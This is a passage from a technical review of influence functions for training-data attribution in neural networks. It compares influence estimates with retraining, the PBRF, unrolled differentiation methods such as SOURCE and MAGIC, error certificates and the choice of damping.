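Removing more text produces effects that are easier to measure. The researchers behind LoRIF also worked with a set of 232,585 text blocks and ten test passages. For each passage, they removed the blocks that the estimates rated most helpful, retrained GPT-2 small with three seeds, and measured its perplexity on the passage (a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, so lower is better). They did the same with the blocks that the estimates rated most harmful. These are the average changes in perplexity with LoRIF's estimates:

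| Blocks removed | Most helpful removed | Most harmful removed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1 percent | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10 percent | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25 percent | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The predicted signs are right in every row. Removing data also shortened training, because the number of passes stayed the same, and shorter training would normally raise perplexity. That could explain part of the increases in the first column but not the falls in the second. So, as groups, the blocks ranked most helpful do help and those ranked most harmful do harm. The result doesn't show whether the order within each group is correct, or how accurate the predicted sizes are.

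More often, researchers use the linear data-modelling score, which tests sums of estimates against retraining on random halves of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses this test for GPT-2, with 100 sets of retraining results that other researchers had already published. Sharing results saves computing and lets people compare methods on the same measurements. But errors in the individual estimates may cancel in a sum over half the data, so the sum can be accurate even when the estimates are poor. Removing half the data is also a much larger change than removing one example, so good individual estimates can still add up to an inaccurate prediction.

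### Removing a whole property

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues combined retraining with a search for expected examples. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the text and once without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both halves of a fact. They kept only the test cases that the model trained on all the text got right and the other model got wrong. They therefore had better reason to expect certain examples to be influential than Li and colleagues had for most of their tasks.

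To focus on the property itself, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct test sentence and on an incorrect version of it. They then counted how many of the top ten had the property. With the best influence method for each case, the shares for the models trained on the most text were:

- up to 86 percent for sentences such as "There are few cars"
- up to 51 percent for certain questions beginning with words like "which", and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative
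- 30 percent for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself"
- 35 percent for facts in a general collection of texts and 26 percent for facts in Wikipedia

For reflexives, an ordinary keyword search scored 100 percent. It did worse than the best influence method in most of the other cases.

Many of the apparent misses could be genuine influences. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" lacks a reflexive but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "the boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. Sentences that mention only Paris may still make "Paris" a more likely answer. Testing this would require deleting them and retraining, but Sindlinger and colleagues removed everything with the property at once. Filtering out the facts was also difficult.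 Only 52 facts in the general collection and 261 in Wikipedia were ones that the full model had learned and the filtered model hadn't.

Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison of methods suggests that accounting for the Hessian helps. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, and TrackStar, which uses a different approximation of the curvature, did best on facts. A plain comparison of gradients was consistently the weakest. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that curvature made almost no difference. However, Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed, and they scaled every gradient to the same length to stop outliers from dominating. The resulting scores can't predict how much the loss would change, and the scaling favours very short texts. Among the sentences ranked highest for facts, 22 percent had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

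## Why does the estimate miss, and what does it measure instead?

A neural network retrained without one example may start from different parameters, train for longer than the original run, and end far from the original model. The influence estimate describes only a small change to the original model. Bae and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains most of the disagreement between the estimate and retraining, and that the estimate is accurate for a narrower question about the existing model. Schioppa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the training process, which can amplify a small change until no first-order formula predicts the result. Newer methods that differentiate through the whole training run have nevertheless closely predicted the results of retraining for some networks.

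### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae and colleagues changed the retraining procedure one step at a time until it matched the formula, and measured how much the result shifted at each step. Below, θ̃ is the parameter vector at which the original training stopped, and λ is the damping.

| Procedure | What it minimises | Starting point | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
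| Cold-start retraining | R(θ) − L(z, θ)/n | Original initial parameters | |
| Warm-start retraining | The same | θ̃ | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal retraining | The same, plus (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖² | θ̃ | Proximity gap |
| Proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) | As above, but with a penalty for changing the model's predictions in place of R(θ) | θ̃ | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearised PBRF | A quadratic approximation of the PBRF objective | θ̃ | Linearisation error |
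| Influence estimate | LiSSA's approximate solution to the row above | | Solver error |

The warm-start gap exists because a network's loss has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches. The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the parameters near θ̃. The non-convergence gap comes from resuming a training run that had stopped early. Bae and colleagues call these three terms "gaps" because each is a difference between the answers to different questions, and they use "error" only for the other two terms.

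For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The cold-start runs began from the original initial parameters and followed the original order of batches for the length of the original training. These runs then continued for another half of that length. The runs that started from θ̃ also lasted half the length of the original training. The table gives the average distance between the outputs of successive networks on the training data.

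| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
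| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

A multilayer perceptron is a fully connected network, AlexNet and ResNet-20 are image classifiers, and a transformer is the kind of network used in today's language models. In every network, the three gaps together were far larger than the two errors. The errors made up the largest share of the total in the transformer, at 5 percent.

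The sizes of the gaps depend partly on the order of the steps. The proximity penalty limits both the extra training and the response to the deletion, so some of the proximity gap would probably have counted toward the non-convergence gap if Bae and colleagues had measured that gap first.

They also varied the conditions for a multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay shrank all five parts. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error. Depth made little difference, whereas Basu and colleagues had found that greater depth made the estimates worse.

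These distances alone don't explain why influence estimates rank examples badly. If finishing the training moved the test loss by the same amount for all 20 deletions, the gap would be large but the correlation across deletions wouldn't change. The correlations with each procedure are more direct evidence.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF is the result of unlearning one example while otherwise keeping the model close to what it was. It consists of the parameters that minimise

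(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖².

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. Let y be the output on training example i with the parameters θ, and ỹ the output of the original model. Writing Lᵢ for the loss as a function of the output,

Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(ỹ) − ∇Lᵢ(ỹ)ᵀ(y − ỹ).

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss curve above its tangent at ỹ. It is zero if the prediction hasn't changed, and never negative, because the usual losses are convex in the model's output even when they aren't convex in its parameters. For squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for classifiers), this term has the same effect as training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the true labels.

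The second term pushes up the loss on the deleted example, weighted by 1/n as in training. The third term, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters close to θ̃. Whether or not training had converged, θ̃ minimises the first and third terms, so only the second can move the parameters away from θ̃.

The Gauss-Newton matrix is also exact here, because the term it omits is proportional to the model's errors, and those are zero at θ̃ when the model's own predictions serve as the targets. The damped formula with the Gauss-Newton matrix is therefore the exact first derivative of the PBRF, even for a non-convex network that stopped training early.

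The toy case shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. The training data are a hundred copies each of 1, 2 and 6, with a mean of 3, but suppose training stops at θ = 2. We then delete one 6 and use no damping.

| | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Warm-start retraining to the new minimum | +0.9900 |
| New minimum compared with the old minimum | −0.0100 |
| PBRF | −0.0134 |
| Influence estimate | −0.0133 |

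Warm-start retraining moves θ in the opposite direction from the estimate, because almost all of the change comes from finishing the training. The estimate closely matches the PBRF. Both are a third larger than the deletion's effect on the minimum, because the loss gradient for the example 6 is larger at θ = 2 than at θ = 3. Subtracting the effect of the extra training from the retraining result therefore doesn't give the PBRF.

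Bae and colleagues compared the estimated changes in test loss with the changes under three of the procedures, for networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits. These are the Pearson and Spearman correlations:

| Network | PBRF, Pearson | Warm-start, Pearson | Cold-start, Pearson | PBRF, Spearman | Warm-start, Spearman | Cold-start, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 | 0.22 | −0.55 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
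| LeNet | 0.93 | 0.32 | −0.19 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.51 | −0.16 | 0.99 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 | −0.28 | 0.45 | 0.77 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

The estimates agreed with the PBRF far better than with either kind of retraining, though less closely than the Pearson correlations suggest. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation with the PBRF was 0.93, but the Spearman correlation was only 0.52. A few large effects probably account for much of the Pearson figure.

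### Is the PBRF the right target?

Twenty deletions are too few to measure the lower correlations precisely. If the deletions are a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the multilayer perceptron's warm-start correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60. An appendix to the same paper gives a cold-start correlation of −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same test. The interval for the PBRF's correlation of 0.98 runs from about 0.95 to 0.99, so sampling error can't explain the difference between the PBRF and retraining.

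A more serious objection is that the PBRF already includes most of the formula's approximations. Wei and colleagues point out that the PBRF's unusual objective was tailored to be closer to influence functions. High agreement between the estimate and the PBRF shows that the network responds almost linearly to one deletion under these penalties, and that LiSSA solves the resulting equations well. Either could have failed in a neural network, so the test is informative, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is what users want to know.

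Another experiment by Bae and colleagues avoids this objection because it uses only ordinary training. Starting from the trained model, they continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the deleted example. They took the difference between the two sets of final parameters and added it to θ̃. These are the Pearson correlations with the influence estimates for multilayer perceptrons, this time using the full Hessian:

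| Dataset | Warm-start retraining | Difference between two runs | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Images of clothing | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the effect of the extra training raised the correlation in all four cases. This is the paper's best evidence that the estimate measures a real effect of deleting the example, and that unfinished training obscures this effect in the usual test. But both runs start from the trained model, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the example had never been in the training data.

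Basu and colleagues found similar correlations for cold-start and warm-start retraining, which suggests that the warm-start gap may matter less than its size implies. If different starting points were the main reason for the low correlations, the warm-start ones should have been clearly higher. In Bae and colleagues' own experiments, starting from the trained parameters raised the Pearson correlation for three of the five networks and lowered it for VGG13 and ResNet-20. A large warm-start gap is compatible with similar correlations, because the two procedures can produce very different models that match the estimate equally badly. The proximity and non-convergence gaps remain with either starting point.

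Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't depend on exact retraining, and that the PBRF can replace it as the standard for judging estimates. The PBRF is easier to compute, and researchers don't need to add strong regularisation or train for longer than usual to make the test work. In one experiment, they gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a set of handwritten digits, then ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss. Checking the top 20 percent of the PBRF's ranking found more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, and the influence estimates did similarly well. However, they compared these results only with checking images at random. Checking the images with the highest loss would have been a tougher comparison.

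The argument is convincing for finding suspicious examples, where someone will inspect each candidate. It is weaker for claims about how much particular data contributed to a model. The PBRF starts from a model that saw the example throughout training, then removes the example's contribution to the training loss. If the example led the network to start learning a feature early on, and other examples later reinforced it, the PBRF would probably leave most of that feature in place. People who ask whether a patient's record caused a wrong diagnosis, or how much a publisher's text contributed to a model, usually want a comparison with a model that never saw that data.

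### Small changes that grow during training

Schioppa and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the path that training takes. Even with the same initial parameters and the same batches, changing one example's weight slightly alters the first step. The next gradient is then slightly different too, and so on. Their Theorem 2 gives the first-order effect of this chain for stochastic gradient descent. For the removal of example z with a constant step size η, the change Δ in the parameters follows the rule

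Δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Δₜ + (η/n) ∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss used at step t. The last term is the direct effect of leaving z out of that step. The other term carries forward the effects of all the earlier omissions. TracIn, a popular method that adds up dot products of gradients over saved versions of the model, includes only the direct effects. It would therefore give the same answer if the steps came in a different order.

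The rule has the same form as the LiSSA recursion, with training steps in place of solver steps. If the gradient and curvature stay constant, the curvature is positive, and the step size is small enough, Δ settles at the influence formula's value. In a direction with negative curvature, Δ grows instead. At a constant curvature of −5, about the most negative in Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, each step of size 0.01 would multiply Δ by 1.05, or by about 130 over a hundred steps.

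Their Theorem 3 limits how far apart two runs can drift. It assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region, that reweighting by ε changes each gradient by at most Cε, and that the loss and its gradient change at a rate of at most A as the parameters move. Each step can then add ηCε through the reweighting, plus ηA times the distance already between the runs. The distance can therefore grow like compound interest. If S is the sum of the step sizes so far, it is at most

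CεS(1 + exp(2AS)).

A first-order expansion needs the distance to stay roughly proportional to ε, with a factor that doesn't become huge. Once the exponential is large, the bound no longer guarantees this. But it is only an upper bound, and the runs might still stay close, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance in two networks: BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They took a partly trained model, gave extra weight to 16 training examples, and tracked its distance from an unmodified run that used the same batches. The distance grew exponentially in both networks, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, the fitted growth rates ranged from 30 to 130, so each increase of 0.01 in the sum of the step sizes multiplied the distance by between 1.3 and 3.7.

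They also measured how long the predictions remained useful. For each of 32 training examples, they resumed training with that example's loss slightly downweighted and tracked the change in loss on 16 test examples. They compared these changes with influence scores calculated at the starting point, and repeated the experiment nine times. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and hovered around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high, and it declined steadily.

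Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict only the effects of a limited amount of fine-tuning and should not be tested by full retraining. They propose using them for quick corrections. To fix a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed those examples' labels to the right answer, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this did much better than relabelling random training examples with the same label. With the ResNet, it raised the success rate by an average of only 2 percent. They attribute the difference to less accurate influence scores for the ResNet.

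### Sensitivity to further training

Wei and colleagues also use further training as the target, because they want a test that needs only the finished model. They train that model further with and without the example, subtract one test loss from the other, and average the difference over many random orders of the data. The subtraction removes the effect of the extra training, much as in Bae and colleagues' two-run experiment.

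Their Proposition 1 shows what the influence formula calculates in this setting. It replaces the loss near the final parameters with a damped quadratic, and requires only that the damping be large enough to outweigh any negative curvature. The loss needn't be convex, and the gradient needn't be zero. With g for the gradient of the average loss at the end of training, the first-order effect of removing z is

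(1/n)(H + λI)⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ̃) + ∇²L(z, θ̃) Δ₀], where Δ₀ = −(H + λI)⁻¹g.

Δ₀ is the change in the parameters that further training on all the data would produce. If the model is already at a stationary point, Δ₀ is zero and only the usual damped formula remains. Otherwise, that formula omits a term that differs from example to example. Koh and Liang drop the same term in their argument about unfinished training, and omitting it can reverse the sign of an estimate. The result applies to the quadratic, not to the network, so it doesn't show how well the formula predicts a longer period of further training.

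Wei and colleagues compared several methods with actual further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews. They averaged over 100 random orders of the data and measured agreement by cosine similarity, which ignores the overall scale of the scores but not their signs. A plain dot product of gradients often agreed well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA were steadier and sometimes improved with more training, but they never agreed as well as the dot product did at its best.

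The influence functions' steadiness seems to conflict with the fading that Schioppa and colleagues saw. Averaging may partly explain the difference, because the drift specific to one data order tends to cancel out over many orders. Agreement rose as more orders were averaged, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20. The steady results also came mainly from small networks on tabular data. For CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, agreement was much lower for every method, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not approximate further training at all on those two datasets. Asking about the finished model instead therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

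### A shift in the distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues still aim to predict the result of retraining, but they treat each trained model as one draw from a distribution. To approximate a set of models trained without example z, they use the formula to shift the parameters of each model trained on all the data by (1/n)H⁺∇L(z, θ̂), where H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian.

This offers another explanation for the failed retraining tests. Deleting one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of trained models only slightly, while individual training runs vary a lot, so retraining once per deletion gives little information about the shift. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken, and say that common attribution methods can approximate the retrained distribution well. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they used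 influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make the model's output more consistent from run to run, and retraining confirmed that it did.

They prove two results without assuming convexity. One is their theorem about stochastic gradient descent and the pseudoinverse formula. In effect, under the theorem's conditions, the rule for Δ above settles at the value given by that formula once training approaches a local minimum, except for movement along flat directions. Schioppa and colleagues' experiments show what can happen before training reaches that stage.

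Their other result, Theorem 3, considers a distribution of trained models rather than a training path. It assumes a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as its loss rises. A noisy variant of stochastic gradient descent has this distribution in the long run. As the noise goes to zero, the probability concentrates on the global minima, and the theorem shows that shifting every model by the influence formula is then close to the best small shift. The shifted distribution differs from the distribution for the reweighted loss only on the order of ε².

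The theorem requires the deleted example's loss to be the same at every global minimum. Otherwise, removing the example could make some minima better than others and change how often training ends at each one. The formula can't account for this because it only moves each model slightly within its own valley.

The loss with two valleys, (θ² − 1)² + 0.01θ, shows how much that can matter. Suppose training starts at a uniformly random point between −1 and 1, and we remove the example that contributes 0.02θ. Both minima move to the right by 0.0025, as the formula predicts. But the ridge between the valleys moves from 0.0025 to −0.0025, so 0.25 percent of the starting points now lead to the other valley, about 2 units away. Those runs add 0.005 to the average change, bringing it to 0.0075, three times the prediction, although the formula is almost exactly right for the other 99.75 percent of runs.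 Whether real networks behave like this depends on how often one deletion sends training to a substantially different minimum.

### Differentiating through the training run

Another approach, called unrolled differentiation, uses the rule for Δ directly to work out how each example's weight affects every step of training. It needs no minimum and no inverse Hessian, and it can account for the step sizes, the optimiser and when the model saw an example. Its drawback is the computation or memory it needs. Following the rule forwards, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues do, takes little memory but requires a separate calculation for each training example. Working backwards from a test loss covers all the training examples at once, but the obvious method stores the parameters from every step.

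Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid most of this storage with a method called SOURCE. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Wang and colleagues note that it also assumes the gradients and curvatures at different steps to be independent. Within a segment of K steps of size η, the effect of an example along a direction with curvature σ is its gradient, divided by n, times

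(1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ.

For a long segment or a steep direction, this multiplier is close to 1/σ, as in the influence formula. In a flat direction, it can't exceed ηK, because K steps of size η can move the parameters only a limited distance. A damping of 1/(ηK) has nearly the same effect. The table compares the multipliers for 100 steps of size 0.1, which correspond to a damping of 0.1.

| Curvature | Exact inverse | SOURCE | Damped inverse |
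|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

SOURCE therefore gives a reason to use damping and a way to choose its size from the length of training. With a single segment, it reduces approximately to the damped influence formula. With several segments, it multiplies an earlier segment's effect by exp(−ηKσ) for each later segment, so an example's early effects fade along steep directions but persist along flat ones. This makes it possible to analyse a model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned, whereas the influence formula treats the final parameters as optimal for the data from both stages.

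In the 2024 experiments, Bae and colleagues used six saved versions of the model for SOURCE, so it took about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same EK-FAC approximation. They tested networks with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. SOURCE predicted the effects of retraining without groups of examples better than the existing methods did. Its advantage was clearest for models that hadn't converged or had trained in several stages. Because these tests removed groups and averaged over random seeds, they don't measure SOURCE's accuracy for a single deletion.

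Ilyas and Engstrom calculate the derivative exactly. Their method, MAGIC, uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which goes through the training run in reverse. At each step, it restores the model's state and calculates how that step's batch contributed to the final test loss. It stores a small number of states and recomputes the rest. For T training steps, it takes on the order of T log T further steps, and its memory use grows with log T. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports such calculations for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

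To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples and retrained with the same initial parameters and data order. With 1 percent of the data removed, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. The older methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached at most 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while the older methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude. The test puts the older methods at somewhat of a disadvantage because they are designed to predict an average over random seeds.

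These results also limit how far Schioppa and colleagues' conclusion applies. MAGIC is a first-order approximation too, and it stayed accurate to the end of training, even with 1 percent of the data removed. Its accuracy fell when 20 percent was removed, as one would expect from a first-order approximation. In these networks, then, the first-order approach worked for small removals, and the older methods failed because they estimated the derivative badly.

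The two methods close different gaps:

| Source of disagreement | SOURCE | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Follows the original training run approximately | Follows it exactly, for one seed |
| Proximity gap | Replaces damping with the limits set by the length of training | Uses no damping |
| Non-convergence gap | Doesn't assume convergence | Doesn't assume convergence |
| Linearisation error | Remains | Remains |
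| Solver error | Approximates the curvature with EK-FAC | Solves no inverse-Hessian equation |

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and the exponential drift in Schioppa and colleagues' experiments may be a result of this. Finding a smooth version of a procedure can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

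MAGIC runs a separate backward pass for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, this took 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods can reuse most of their work for further test images, so they take less total time after roughly 20 to 100 images. Running MAGIC on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than a hundred days on that processor. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes, however, that one pass gives predictions for its test example under every possible subset of the training data. MAGIC therefore suits someone who wants to investigate a few predictions in depth and has the code, the data and the original random seed.

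## Can anyone tell whether a particular estimate is good?

The influence formula returns a number without an error bar. Rubinstein and Hopkins showed that, for a convex model, users can sometimes bound the gap between an influence estimate and the result of retraining without having to retrain. As of December 2026, there seems to be no useful bound of this kind for an ordinary neural network. Several checks exist, but most test many estimates at once or compare an estimate with something other than retraining.

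### Guarantees for neural networks

Rubinstein and Hopkins wrote in May 2026 that significant questions remain about the accuracy of these methods in neural networks. One reason to expect difficulty, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, is that computing the exact effect of one training example on a multilayer network can be NP-complete in the worst case, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network.

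Zhang and Zhang prove that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, the relative error of Koh and Liang's estimate is at least μ/(μ + λ), apart from a term that is usually small. Here λ is the strength of the penalty and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of similarities between the training inputs. If μ and λ are equal, the estimate is off by at least half. The corresponding upper limit uses the largest eigenvalue, which grows with the number of examples. With many examples, that limit is close to 100 percent, which is the relative error of an estimate of zero.

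In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) report what they believe are the first informative certificates for attribution in neural networks. They use TRAK, which treats the network as linear in its parameters. For each TRAK score, they calculate an interval meant to contain the score after any change to the training data up to a chosen size. If the intervals for two training examples don't overlap, the method certifies their order. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it certified 68.7 percent of pairs, but none when they measured changes to the data by ordinary distance.

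These certificates show that a ranking is stable, but a stable ranking can still disagree with retraining. Li, Li and Chen also trained only the network's last layer, which has 5,130 parameters and a convex loss. Their results for the new distance and for ordinary distance aren't directly comparable, because the new distance changes which datasets count as close to the original. For test images unlike the training data, they cap a quantity that sets the width of the interval. The cap makes the interval narrower, so the guarantee may fail for those images, although they call the cap conservative.

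*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the effect of removing examples and retraining. The method tracks a range of possible values for every parameter through training. At each step, the range must allow for examples missing from the current batch and for the effects of earlier omissions. If someone removes up to k examples and retrains with the same initial parameters, data order and settings, the new parameters must lie within the final range. That range also limits the test loss, so an influence estimate that predicts a loss outside those limits must be wrong for that training run.

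However, the range can become far too wide. In the toy case with training data 1, 2 and 6, each gradient step of size 0.05 brings two runs on the same data 10 percent closer together. Plain interval arithmetic treats the parameter and its gradient as unrelated, so it widens the range by 10 percent instead. After 100 steps, the range would be about 14,000 times its initial width. Sosnin and colleagues describe more precise alternatives, but the most precise one requires solving NP-hard problems.

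A certificate can also rule out the claim that one training example decided a prediction. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calls a prediction unlearning-safe if removing up to k training examples would leave it unchanged. But the certificate doesn't show how much removing them would change the loss, so it can't confirm an influence estimate.

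### Noise in the retraining

The most direct check is to retrain without the example. Basu and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. They picked two test images at random, a kit fox with a loss of 2.634 and a Gila monster with a loss of 0.081. For each, they took the 50 training images with the largest estimated influence, removed them one at a time, and continued training for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5 percent of the original training. For both test images, the Pearson and Spearman correlations between estimated and measured effects were below 0.15.

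Then they trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data. Its accuracy barely changed, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The image whose loss fell must be the kit fox, because the Gila monster's loss was too low to fall that far. Extra training alone therefore removed about a quarter of the kit fox's loss.

This shift wouldn't affect the correlations if it were the same in all 50 runs. But the retraining results varied a lot, and Basu and colleagues suspect that incomplete convergence was partly to blame. By one measure, their model's convergence was not unusual, since its gradient norm was 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50. With measurements this noisy, even perfect estimates might have had low correlations, so we can learn little from the experiment about how good the estimates were.

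Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, but measuring a small effect takes a great many of them. Suppose that deleting an example changes the test loss by 0.0001, and that the loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. We would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it to get a standard error half the size of the effect. Using the same seeds for both sets can lower this number if runs that share a seed stay close to each other.

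Researchers tend to retrain without the examples that have the largest estimates, since those effects should be the easiest to measure. Good agreement between estimated and measured effects for these examples is weak evidence that the other estimates are accurate. In Basu and colleagues' small MNIST network, for instance, agreement was poor for the examples with the lowest influence. This test also misses any example with a small estimate and a large effect. A random sample of deletions would include such examples, but most of the effects would be close to zero and hard to measure.

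### Choosing the settings without an answer key

An influence estimate depends on settings such as the damping, and users usually have no correct answers to tune them against. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, compared several attribution methods over many settings, using 50 retrained models for each test. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradients, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining. The best settings also differed between models and datasets, so a value that worked in a published experiment may not work elsewhere.

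The quality of the estimate also depends on when in training users calculate it. Scores from the fifth epoch did best for a small network on handwritten digits but poorly for a ResNet-9 on photographs. Longer training sometimes made the scores worse, and Wang, Deng and colleagues leave the reason open. Zhang and Zhang's work suggests that the influences themselves may change during training. They flipped 40 percent of the training labels and used their wide-network theory to track influence as training progressed. The wrongly labelled images' share of the most influential examples grew at first, then shrank once the network had learned their labels.

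Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping λ without retraining. Let v be the gradient of the model's output on a test example, and let F be the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over the training examples, which stands in for the Hessian. They calculate

tₖ = vᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFv for k = 1, 2 and 3, and then ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃).

ξ lies between 0 and 1. With very heavy damping, all directions count about equally and ξ approaches 1. With light damping, ξ is small if the flattest directions dominate t₃. They choose the λ at which ξ averages 0.5 over a set of test examples. They tested this choice in six settings covering four combinations of model and data, and the chosen λ generally did much better than no damping and was often close to the best value.

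They chose 0.5 because it worked in all their experiments, though 0.4 and 0.6 did about as well. The theory behind the method doesn't determine this value. They judged it by how well the scores predicted the results of retraining on random subsets of the data, so the chosen damping may not be the best one for single deletions. Even with the best available damping, the estimate can be poor.

### Examples that the model already fits

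In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on a training example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An example with p = 0.99 therefore gets a small influence estimate, even if it belongs to a group from which the model learned an important pattern.

Suppose 100 training examples have the same label and share a feature that no other example has. An L2 penalty holds the feature's coefficient at 4.60, which gives a predicted probability of 0.99 for that label. We remove either one of these examples or all of them, keep the penalty the same, and look at the loss on a test example with the same feature and label.

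| | One example removed | All 100 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in coefficient, estimated | −0.0083 | −0.83 |
| Change in coefficient, retraining | −0.0083 | −4.60 |
| Change in test loss, estimated | +0.00008 | +0.008 |
| Change in test loss, retraining | +0.00008 | +0.68 |

The estimate for a single example is correct. Deleting that example hardly matters, because the other 99 contain the same pattern. Exact retraining would give the same answer, so this is a limitation of asking about single deletions. The error comes from adding up all 100 estimates, which gives a change in test loss about 80 times too small. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that related examples can have a total effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects, and that earlier studies found this in practice.

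The estimate for a single example can also be wrong if the model fits the example well only because it was in the training data. As in linear regression, the estimate then uses an error that the example has made smaller. In Zhang and Zhang's wide networks, if the model's error on the example is 0.01 after training on it and would have been 1 without it, the estimate is about 100 times too small. On two image datasets, they found that the estimates tended to have larger relative errors for images in sparsely populated regions of the data.

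A redundant example and a memorised one can both have p = 0.99, so the gradient alone can't distinguish them. In a convex model, leverage can, because it is low for the redundant example and high for the memorised one, but computing its counterpart in a large network takes far more computation.

The gradient of the test loss also contains a factor of 1 − p, but users can avoid this one by estimating the change in a different output. Wang, Deng and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient in logistic regression doesn't shrink as p approaches 1. In the example above, the estimated change in the log-odds from removing the whole group is −0.83 and the true change is −4.60. The estimate is still 5.5 times too small, compared with 80 times for the test loss.

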